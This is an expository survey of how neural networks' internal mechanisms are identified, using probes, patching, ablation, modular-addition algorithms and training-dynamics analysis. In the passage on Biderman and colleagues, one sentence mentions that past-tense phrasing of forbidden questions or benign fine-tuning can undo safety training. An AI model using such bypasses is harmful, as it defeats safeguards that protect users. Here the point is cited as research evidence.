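# Identifying which internal rules a neural network uses from its training dynamics

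## Rules, mechanisms and the record of training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. People choose the training examples and write the procedure that adjusts the numbers, but nobody writes the steps the trained network uses to get from a question to an answer. Two networks can therefore give the same answers but compute them differently. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out these steps, usually by analysing the parts of a finished network. In a smaller body of work, researchers study networks while they learn. This raises the question of whether the way a network acquired an ability, especially whether it did so in stages, shows which steps it uses.

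For example, suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. The task is to give the final order. One procedure combines neighbouring instructions into a single rearrangement, then combines the results in the same way until only one rearrangement remains. Another uses the fact that any rearrangement can be made by swapping two cups at a time, and that the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. It first finds whether the whole list is odd or even by counting, without tracking any cup. This rules out three of the six possible orders, and the procedure then chooses among the other three.

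If two networks do this task equally well, one with the shortcut and one without, their learning curves (plots of performance against training time) might show which is which. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on tasks of this kind. The curves differed in their runs, with the shortcut networks getting the odd-or-even part right well before the full order. But the researchers had also examined the insides of finished networks, so they knew what the two kinds were. It is much less clear whether a curve would justify the same conclusion without that knowledge.

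### What happens in training

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Pythia-160M, a small language model that Li and colleagues used in many of their runs, has about 160 million of them. Training starts from random values, or from the values produced by an earlier round of training, and changes them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer.

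If all six orders of the cups are equally common, a network that has learned nothing does best by spreading its probability evenly over all six, which gives an average loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. A network that has learned only the odd-or-even shortcut can spread its probability evenly over three orders, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. A network that puts all its probability on the right order has a loss of zero. If the loss stays near 1.10 for a while before falling further, that hints that the network learned the shortcut first, but does not prove it, because any other way of narrowing six orders down to three would give the same loss.

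Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For every parameter, the training program calculates how the loss on a batch of examples would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the directions that lower the loss, and repeats this with another batch, often many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the network's answers, so gradient descent does not separately select for the steps a person would consider the right way to reach them.

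During training, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working network, so researchers can run any analysis on it that they could run on the finished network. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describe saving checkpoints at regular or logarithmically spaced steps, running the same analyses on each, and plotting the results against training time. The training trajectory is the whole sequence of parameters, internal states and outputs, and a loss curve captures very little of it.

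The starting values and the order of the examples in a training run are also random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so a new seed gives a new run. The differences between runs can be more than minor, because Li and colleagues obtained networks of both kinds from runs that differed only in the order of the data.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and assigns each position a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream.

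Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, according to how well the contents match in a way the head has learned, and it adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there to the stream. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. If h is the residual stream on entry to a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

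h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attention(h) is the sum of what all the heads in the layer write. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Because everything happens by addition, the stream at any depth equals the original input plus whatever the components have written so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treat this as central to the field, since it lets a researcher separate out the contribution of one component.

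The induction head is a good first example of components that work together. Given the sequence

A B C A B

a sensible guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the last time. A transformer can arrive at this guess with two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so that the position of C now also carries the information "preceded by B". The second head, working at the final B, gives most of its weight to earlier positions with exactly that record, finds C, and raises the probability of C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the reason why one layer will not do: until the first head has acted, the position of C and the final B have no information in common. Ordinary attention heads acquire this behaviour in training, without any special design.

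Strictly, only the second head is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token a more probable output.

### Rules and the parts that carry them out

A rule, or algorithm, is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs that can be stated without mentioning the parts of a network. An example is "find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it". The mechanism is the set of parts and interactions that carry out the rule in a particular network. In this example, it is the two heads and the record that passes from one to the other. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is the part of the network's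 computational graph that produces the behaviour in question. The graph's nodes are components, and its connections are flows of information between them.

A heuristic is a rule that relies on some easy feature and gives right or partly right answers on only some inputs. The odd-or-even count is a heuristic for the cups, because on its own it only narrows the possible orders to three. There are more familiar examples in language. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head favours "sat". A network that had only stored the fact that "sat" often follows "cat" in its training text might do the same, so nobody could distinguish the two by their answers on this sentence.

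The two networks behave differently when the words are replaced with random tokens. The stored word pairs become useless, while the induction rule still works because it applies to any A and B. Inputs of a kind that training did not contain are called out-of-distribution, and they are the practical reason to care about mechanisms. Good results on familiar inputs justify confidence about unfamiliar ones only if the network reaches its answers in a way that still works there. The shuffling networks also behave differently on lists longer than those in training, where the ones without the shortcut tend to perform better.

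### Reading, replacing and removing internal states

Three techniques recur in work on mechanisms, and they support claims of different strength.

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property from a network's internal states. To look for the odd-or-even shortcut, a researcher feeds the network many lists of shuffles, records the vector at a chosen layer, trains the classifier to predict from the vector alone whether the list was odd or even, and then tests it on new lists. High accuracy means that the information is present at that layer, but not that later layers use it, since it may be left over from earlier processing. A powerful classifier may also work the property out for itself or memorise its examples. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, often ones that compute only weighted sums of the vector's entries, and compare them with probes trained on random labels.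 If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 50% on random ones, the result is evidence about the network. If it scores 90% on random labels, its accuracy on the real ones may come from the probe's own ability to learn or memorise. Low accuracy does not prove that the property is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

Activation patching tests for use. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, illustrates it with landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher stores an internal state from the first run, for instance the output of one attention head, and inserts it at the same place during the second run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the model uses something in that state to choose its answer. One can put a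 figure on the movement. Let D be the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The score is then

(D with the patch − D for the Colosseum) / (D for the Eiffel Tower − D for the Colosseum)

If D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score near 1 means the patch restored almost all of the original preference, and a score near 0 means it made almost no difference.

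In an ablation, the researcher removes or blanks a component and observes what the network can no longer do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example, in which models had to predict artificial sequences by in-context learning, adapting to the examples in the input while their parameters stayed fixed. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before, though still better than chance. As a control, they blanked the same number of randomly chosen other heads. This had little or no effect, so the number of heads blanked does not by itself explain the damage.

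Such an experiment is evidence that a component is necessary for a behaviour. To show that a circuit is also sufficient, researchers disrupt everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. Real circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and that networks often contain redundant pathways. An ablation that has no effect may therefore only mean that another part of the network performed the same function.

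Probing a series of checkpoints shows when a piece of information became readable, and ablating a component at each checkpoint shows when that component became necessary. The two may have happened at different points in training.

### The finished network and the process that made it

Most mechanistic research examines a single finished network. Kendiukhov compares this to studying the anatomy of a mature organism, and compares the study of training to embryology. There is good reason to study the finished network, because its parameters, together with the input, determine what it computes. Two runs that ended with the same parameters would have produced the same network, however different their learning curves. People also use the finished network, so someone who wants to know why it gave a certain answer needs an account of that network, and its training history is at best indirect evidence.

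Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that models should be studied as processes. The subtitle borrows a film-making phrase for leaving problems in a shoot to be repaired in post-production. Biderman and colleagues think AI research does the same when it corrects a model's bad behaviour after training without finding out how the behaviour arose. They accept that knowing why a model gave a particular output is useful for purposes such as product assurance and legal compliance. But they hold that the better question for a science is why the model developed the behaviour at all, because an account of the process applies to every network the process produces.

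Most circuit studies look at one model, often at a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists in a model trained with another seed. Their evidence includes research by Tigges and others, which found that broad mechanisms persisted across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual neurons involved kept changing. A description that names individual neurons would then include details specific to one training run.

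Another of their examples shows more directly how training history can help. Some neurons respond to just one class of output, and these selective neurons once seemed a promising way to explain what a network does. Experiments then indicated that this selectivity harms performance, and research on training found that the neurons were left over from its early phase. Anyone who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for working parts. Still, the training record was used here to correct a doubtful interpretation, not to identify a mechanism on its own.

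Most of the objections that Biderman and colleagues answer are practical. Some opponents think large experiments, benchmarks and later repairs are enough as long as systems keep improving. Others consider networks too complex, or training too random, for useful theory, and many who work on safety argue that deployed systems need protection now. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term repairs are needed but point out that they fail easily, because further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and so can putting a forbidden question in the past tense. In reply to the sceptics, they cite scaling laws, which predict a model's final loss reasonably accurately from its size and the amount of computation. This is a fair reply to the claim that training is too random to predict, but it gives less support to claims about mechanisms, since two networks with the same loss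 may work differently inside.

They want a science of training to let researchers predict a model's properties before a run ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably gives the desired result. They distinguish these abilities from understanding, and write that one could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. Similarly, a researcher might correctly sort every shuffling network into one of two groups by its learning curve without knowing what either group computes.

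## When different mechanisms produce the same behaviour

Two networks behave the same only on a particular set of inputs, and the choice of inputs determines how much their behaviour reveals about their internal rules. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and giving the remainder after division by 59. Clocks work the same way with 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, or 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The researchers trained the networks on a random 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and kept the other 20% for testing.

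If "same behaviour" means giving the same answers to the training questions, a huge number of mechanisms qualify. A network could store those answers in a table and guess the rest. About 696 questions remain, each with 59 possible answers, so more than 10^1,200 complete tables agree with the training set. Only one of these tables also answers every test question correctly, because the training and test sets together contain every possible question in this task. Such complete coverage is unusual. A test set for a language model, for example, can cover only a tiny part of what people might type.

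Two networks can give the same answer to every possible question and still use different mechanisms. A network gives each candidate answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhong and colleagues kept only networks that got every test question right, but the logits of these networks still differed in ways that gave clues to their mechanisms. Requiring equal logits on every input would exclude more mechanisms but would still leave more than one, because different series of steps can compute exactly the same function.

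### Adding on a circle

Zhong and colleagues describe two rules for modular addition, Clock and Pizza. Clock, which Nanda and others had already found in trained networks, places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For example, each hour on a clock face is 30°, so adding 8 and 6 means adding 240° and 180°. The sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

The network holds these positions as coordinates, which for a number a are (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 360° × k/p, where p is the modulus and k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on goes round the circle before it returns to its start. An ordinary clock face has p = 12 and k = 1. To add two angles in this form, one has to multiply coordinates:

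cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

For 8 and 6 the coordinates are (−0.50, −0.87) and (−1, 0), and the formulas give (0.50, 0.87), the position of 2. The network then compares this point with the position of each candidate answer c, which gives the logit

Q(Clock) = cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example, this is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite it on the circle.

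Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two positions. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is again 2. Every other pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 30°, directly opposite 210°, and doubling 30° also gives 60°. The lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network only has to find which slices the midpoint falls in.

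Doubling an angle might seem to require multiplication too, but absolute values do it well enough. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and the neurons of an MLP can easily produce absolute values. With this approximation, 8 and 6 lead to a point at about 63° instead of 60°, which is still closer to 2 than to any other number. The logit is approximately

Q(Pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

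The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It equals 1 when a and b are the same number and shrinks as they move apart on the circle. For 8 and 6, it multiplies every logit by 0.87, so 2 still has the highest logit.

The factor is zero for 8 + 2. The two numbers are at 240° and 60°, directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every candidate answer gets a logit of zero. The same happens with 7 + 1, 9 + 3 and every other opposite pair, though their sums differ. Clock still gets the right answer because it adds the angles, and 240° + 60° = 300°, the position of 10.

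With twelve numbers, adding a second circle with another frequency does not solve the problem. At every odd frequency, 8 and 2 are still opposite. At every even frequency, they share a position, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible, but 10 and 4 also share a position and tie for the answer. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often form an additional kind of circle, which they call an accompanying pizza. It takes the midpoint at twice the original frequency and then favours the number directly opposite that point on the original circle. At twice the frequency, 8 and 2 are both at 120°, so their midpoint is too. The opposite point is 300°, which is the position of 10 on the original circle.

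With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and adding ordinary frequencies is enough to cover the weak pairs. Modulo 59, for example, two numbers that differ by 29 are almost opposite at k = 1, where the factor is about 0.03, but almost side by side at k = 2, where it is 0.999. Because each frequency is weak for different pairs, a network that adds up the logits from several circles can give the right answer for every pair.

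Zhong and colleagues tested this on a trained Pizza network by cutting down its embedding, the table that holds a vector for each number. The network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. With the reduced embedding, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. When they reduced a Clock network's embedding in the same way, its accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it answered every question correctly with three circles.

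### How Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart

The two example networks differed in one design choice, how attention worked. The Clock network was a standard one-layer transformer. In the Pizza network, the researchers fixed the attention weights, so attention always mixed the two inputs in the same way. Learned attention weights depend on the input and multiply what the head copies, so a network can use them to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, whereas fixed weights only allow attention to add the coordinates.

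To sort large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues used two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a small change in the vector for a with how it responds to a small change in the vector for b. If E(a) and E(b) are these vectors and Q is the logit for some candidate answer,

gradient symmetricity = average similarity of ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b)

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the average runs over many choices of a, b and answer. A midpoint moves equally whichever end one nudges, so Pizza should score close to 1. In Clock the effect of nudging a depends on where b is, so the gradients generally differ. The Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33.

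Distance irrelevance uses only the logits for correct answers:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

with spread measured as a standard deviation. In a Pizza network, pairs with the same difference should have similar logits, which makes the ratio small. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, and Zhong and colleagues give 0.4 as the rough border between typical cases. They treat a low value as the decisive sign of Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock.

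The researchers then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and fully learned. Clock replaced Pizza above a certain proportion of learned attention, and this proportion was higher in wider networks. Some networks may have been hybrids, with some circles following one rule and some the other. The attention design alone did not determine which rule a network learned, because after several tries the researchers also obtained a Pizza network with ordinary attention. An early checkpoint would not have been enough to identify the final rule either, because in one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

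A larger limitation is that some networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had arranged their numbers in clean circles. Others had arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the rules behind these arrangements for later research. Their measures can help to distinguish Clock from Pizza, but are of little use for understanding a network that uses a third rule.

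### One procedure or two?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all of these networks carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one split a sum with a large modulus into sums with smaller ones. To find 50 + 51 modulo 91, for example, one can use the factors 7 and 13. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, which add to 3, so the answer must be 3, 10, 17, 24 or another number in that series. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add to 23 and leave a remainder of 10, so the answer must be 10, 23, 36 or another number in that series. The only number below 91 in both series is 10.

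Each of these series is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so exact cosets are of no use there. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers to which a neuron responds in nearly the same way. They found that almost every neuron in the first MLP layer followed a simple wave pattern before its activation function:

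N(a, b) = cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − u))

Here s and u are the inputs to which the neuron responds most strongly. At k = 2 the wave has two peaks across the 59 numbers, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 29 and 30. These three numbers belong to one approximate coset. When both inputs are near peaks, the neuron raises the logit for s + u and for other answers that look similar at its frequency. Neurons with other frequencies raise the logits for other sets of answers, and only the correct answer gets a large increase from all of them.

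McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough. Earlier studies found between three and seven frequencies in such networks, and in new experiments over a wide range of moduli, the number grew roughly logarithmically.

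The experiments covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Across much of a large grid of training settings, the researchers could replace neurons with fitted waves and keep accuracy at 100%, although later transformer layers required a more complicated kind of wave. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the architectures preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. This is good evidence for the account, because the formulas for Clock and Pizza don't favour such frequencies. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a multidimensional version of the theorem in networks trained on a related family of tasks.

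On this view, Clock and Pizza implement the same algorithm in different ways. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs for breadth-first search, a method that explores a web of links by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further. The programs may store their lists differently and compile to quite different machine code, but a programmer would still say both perform breadth-first search.

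Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza architectures do not differ even in the shape of their internal representations. They examined groups of first-layer neurons with the same frequency in Zhong and colleagues' saved networks. If attention had already added the angles, as in Clock, the states of these neurons should form a circle. In the saved Clock network they formed a filled disc, almost the same as in the Pizza network. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which inputs each neuron responded to most strongly. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the Clock and Pizza architectures were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were about 0.2 away from a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side instead of mixed together.

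This is strong evidence against the textbook version of Clock, at least as a description of what attention passes to the next layer, but weaker evidence that the architectures don't differ at all. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures on their own networks and found that neither always separates the architectures. Their results still show a very strong difference in gradient symmetricity between the two groups and a moderate one in distance irrelevance. They also report that a few neurons in the networks with learned attention respond to the sum of the inputs in a way that requires some multiplication. The disc describes the first layer, while Zhong and colleagues' measures describe how the whole network turns inputs into logits, so two networks could share the disc and still differ in the measures.

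Whether two networks follow the same rule depends on how much detail a rule should include. "Return the remainder of a + b" describes every correct network, even one that stores all 3,481 answers, while a complete list of parameters describes only one network. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of a whole network, while Zhong and colleagues used it for what the circuit at a single frequency does, so part of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means.

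McCracken and colleagues refer to three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They place their account at the level of the problem, even though they call it an "algorithm", which usually means a procedure. If they are right about the level, their account is not an alternative to Clock and Pizza, which are claims about procedure.

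A coarse description can still be informative if it rules out some networks and makes predictions that could be wrong. The approximate Chinese-remainder account predicts how many frequencies a network will use, while the Clock and Pizza accounts predict which pairs of numbers will cause errors when a researcher removes a circle. Someone who wants to predict those errors needs to distinguish Clock from Pizza, whichever account better summarises the whole network.

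The same choice of level arises with language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, with circuits made of single neurons. The same large components recurred across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks used mostly the same ones too. Individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between its examples, so neither level explained well how the model performs one task in general. Networks can also be described without circuits. Barez and colleagues mention 1990s research on recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. The researchers grouped a network's internal states and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states.

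### Many explanations of one small network

Fixing the level of description does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which learned XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several procedures can compute even this simple gate. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 in either case. The two procedures give the same output for every possible input but compute different intermediate values.

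Méloux and colleagues used both of the usual strategies for finding a mechanism. In one, a researcher first looks for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself and then interprets its parts. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate whose values always matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of more than 45,000.

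The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for where in the network its steps might occur. The test resembles activation patching. A researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be for another input, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

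The number of explanations increased quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

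These numbers depend on how explanations are counted and on how simple the task is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so circuits that share most of their parts still count separately. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so there are few ways to show that an explanation is wrong. When one network had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. Requiring more complex behaviour therefore seems to reduce the number of explanations, but this may not carry over to language models, which have far more components as well as far more tasks.

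Complete enumeration is impossible in a whole language model, but partial tests find similar problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and suggests that structurally different circuits may perform the same function. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, different but defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Circuits that do the same job may simply be spare copies, much as a Pizza network uses several circles in parallel. But if the circuits do different things, at least some of the explanations must be incomplete or wrong.

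*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) searches for circuits by testing every subset of a small group of neurons in an existing language model. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Ablating neurons by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

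Some of the apparent ambiguity may come from treating too many examples as one behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit derived from one version of a task could reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another version. It proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly and then looking for a circuit in each group.

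Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. One is to adopt a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all the relevant internal states, and a researcher who leaves out a component must show that its absence makes no causal difference. Choosing the smallest circuit is a simpler rule, but it did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected because its circuit has one extra neuron.

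They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do. An explanation that holds up under probing, patching, ablation and changes to the input has had more chances to fail than one that passes a single test. A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique. If two explanations both let a researcher predict and control a network, either may be good enough. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

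Testing predictions on new inputs works well when the explanations predict different outputs, as an induction rule and a list of stored word pairs do on random tokens. Two procedures for XOR give the same output on every input, so distinguishing them requires an intervention for which they predict different results, such as removing a neuron that neither explanation was fitted to. In the circle experiments, intact Clock and Pizza networks gave the same answers, but removing circles caused different errors in each.

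A training record can also help researchers choose between explanations that predict different training histories. The claim that one neuron computes AND and another computes OR doesn't imply which became useful first. A researcher would have to add a reason to expect one order, and checkpoints showing the other order could then count as evidence against the combined claim.

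## What counts as a stage in learning

To identify a network's internal rules from its training record, a researcher has to decide when the network learned something. The answer depends on the measure, because one measure of an ability can rise sharply while another measure of the same ability rises steadily in the same training run. A stage is therefore a stretch of training in which a stated measure changes quickly and then levels off, and a plateau is a stretch in which the measure hardly changes.

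### How scoring can create a stage

Suppose a network must produce an answer ten tokens long and gets each token right with probability p. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. This exact-match score stays below 3% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but goes from about 11% to 90% as p rises from 0.8 to 0.99. Someone who plotted only exact match would see a plateau followed by a rapid rise, even if accuracy per token had improved at a constant rate.

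Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to question reports of "emergent abilities", which small language models seem to lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. They compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run, but the same arithmetic applies. They tested models of the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but scores for the same outputs improved smoothly when based on how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer.

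The smaller models also turned out to be more capable than they had seemed. A network that gets each token right with probability p = 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it usually scores zero on a test of a hundred questions. With enough additional questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. The usual score is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so on a question with two options, the score rises from 0 to 1 when the right option's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this score with the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps they examined in another model family disappeared. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a published list for one large benchmark appeared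 under either exact match or the multiple-choice score.

The argument does not explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes on different tokens are not independent, and that some abilities might still appear abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on checkpoints, using two large sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right option all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value, so the scoring did not create the bend in the curves. But the results were plotted against loss, which usually falls more slowly as training continues, so a sharp bend may cover a long period of training.

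The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that, even under continuous scores, runs with different seeds can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming a sudden change: using a continuous score where possible, separating easy examples from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

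### How averaging can hide one

Averaging can have the opposite effect. If a network learns a hundred skills one after another over 10,000 training steps, and the loss on each skill drops from 1 to 0 within a hundred steps, the average loss falls in a straight line, by 0.01 every hundred steps. A network that improved slowly on all hundred skills at once could produce the same line.

In 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned that an average learning curve generally cannot show the shape of the individual curves behind it, because countless different individual curves could produce the same average. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this warning to experiments in which people or animals learn to sort things by a rule. If each participant discovers the rule suddenly but at a different time, the group's average still rises gradually, because it mixes participants who have found the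 rule with those who haven't.

Researchers did not examine individual curves systematically for nearly fifty years, until Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam did so in 2004. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of this research, group averages hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. But individual curves are not always steps. Harris fitted curves to the responses of rats learning to expect food, and found that responding often began late and then increased fairly gradually. The data fitted equally well with a model in which learning grows smoothly from the first trial but produces no response until it passes a threshold. Even an abrupt start in one animal may therefore come from a threshold between learning and behaviour, much as a sudden jump in a multiple-choice score can.

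Neural network researchers can average over examples, skills or training runs with different random seeds. If each run rises sharply at a different time, the average over runs rises gradually, even though no single run did. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over runs treats the differences between them as noise, a choice researchers often make without stating it.

### Dividing the loss into parts

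A loss curve averages the loss over examples, so its shape is hard to interpret. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts) explains that a language model's loss may rise because the model received a batch of gibberish, but it may also rise while the model is developing in-context learning. One remedy is to record the loss on each example separately and look for groups of examples whose losses change together.

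Dividing the loss by example is not enough if one example needs several skills. To add 358 and 467, a network must add the digits in each column and carry a 1 twice. The loss on the hundreds digit may fall once when the network learns to add that column and again when it learns to carry, and the first fall can obscure the second. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore introduces POLCA, a method that divides the loss both by example and by direction of movement in parameter space.

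A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many parameters. The researchers select directions in which the loss curves most sharply at various checkpoints. Between two checkpoints, they approximate the change in an example's loss as

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction)

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is −0.5 in one direction and training moved the parameters 0.2 that way, this movement accounts for a change of −0.1. A movement in another direction may raise the loss on the same example by 0.03, and the total hides both. Adding up the contributions over training gives one curve for each example and direction, and the researchers then group examples with similar curves.

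They tested this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions fairly well but did not match carrying. Even in the group with the highest proportion of carries, only 51.4% of the digits involved one. With random digits, the ones column produces a carry 45% of the time, so the grouping did little to separate digits that involve a carry from those that don't. With POLCA, 97.3% of the digits in the best group involved a carry. About 35% of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups from the ordinary loss curves, changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary average loss was already flat.

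In a second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues studied a transformer with 40 million parameters as it learned from English Wikipedia. They found groups with recognisable grammatical patterns in 22 of the 26 directions they kept. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss on noun phrases that restate a previous noun fell when the loss on similar-looking phrases in lists rose, and vice versa.

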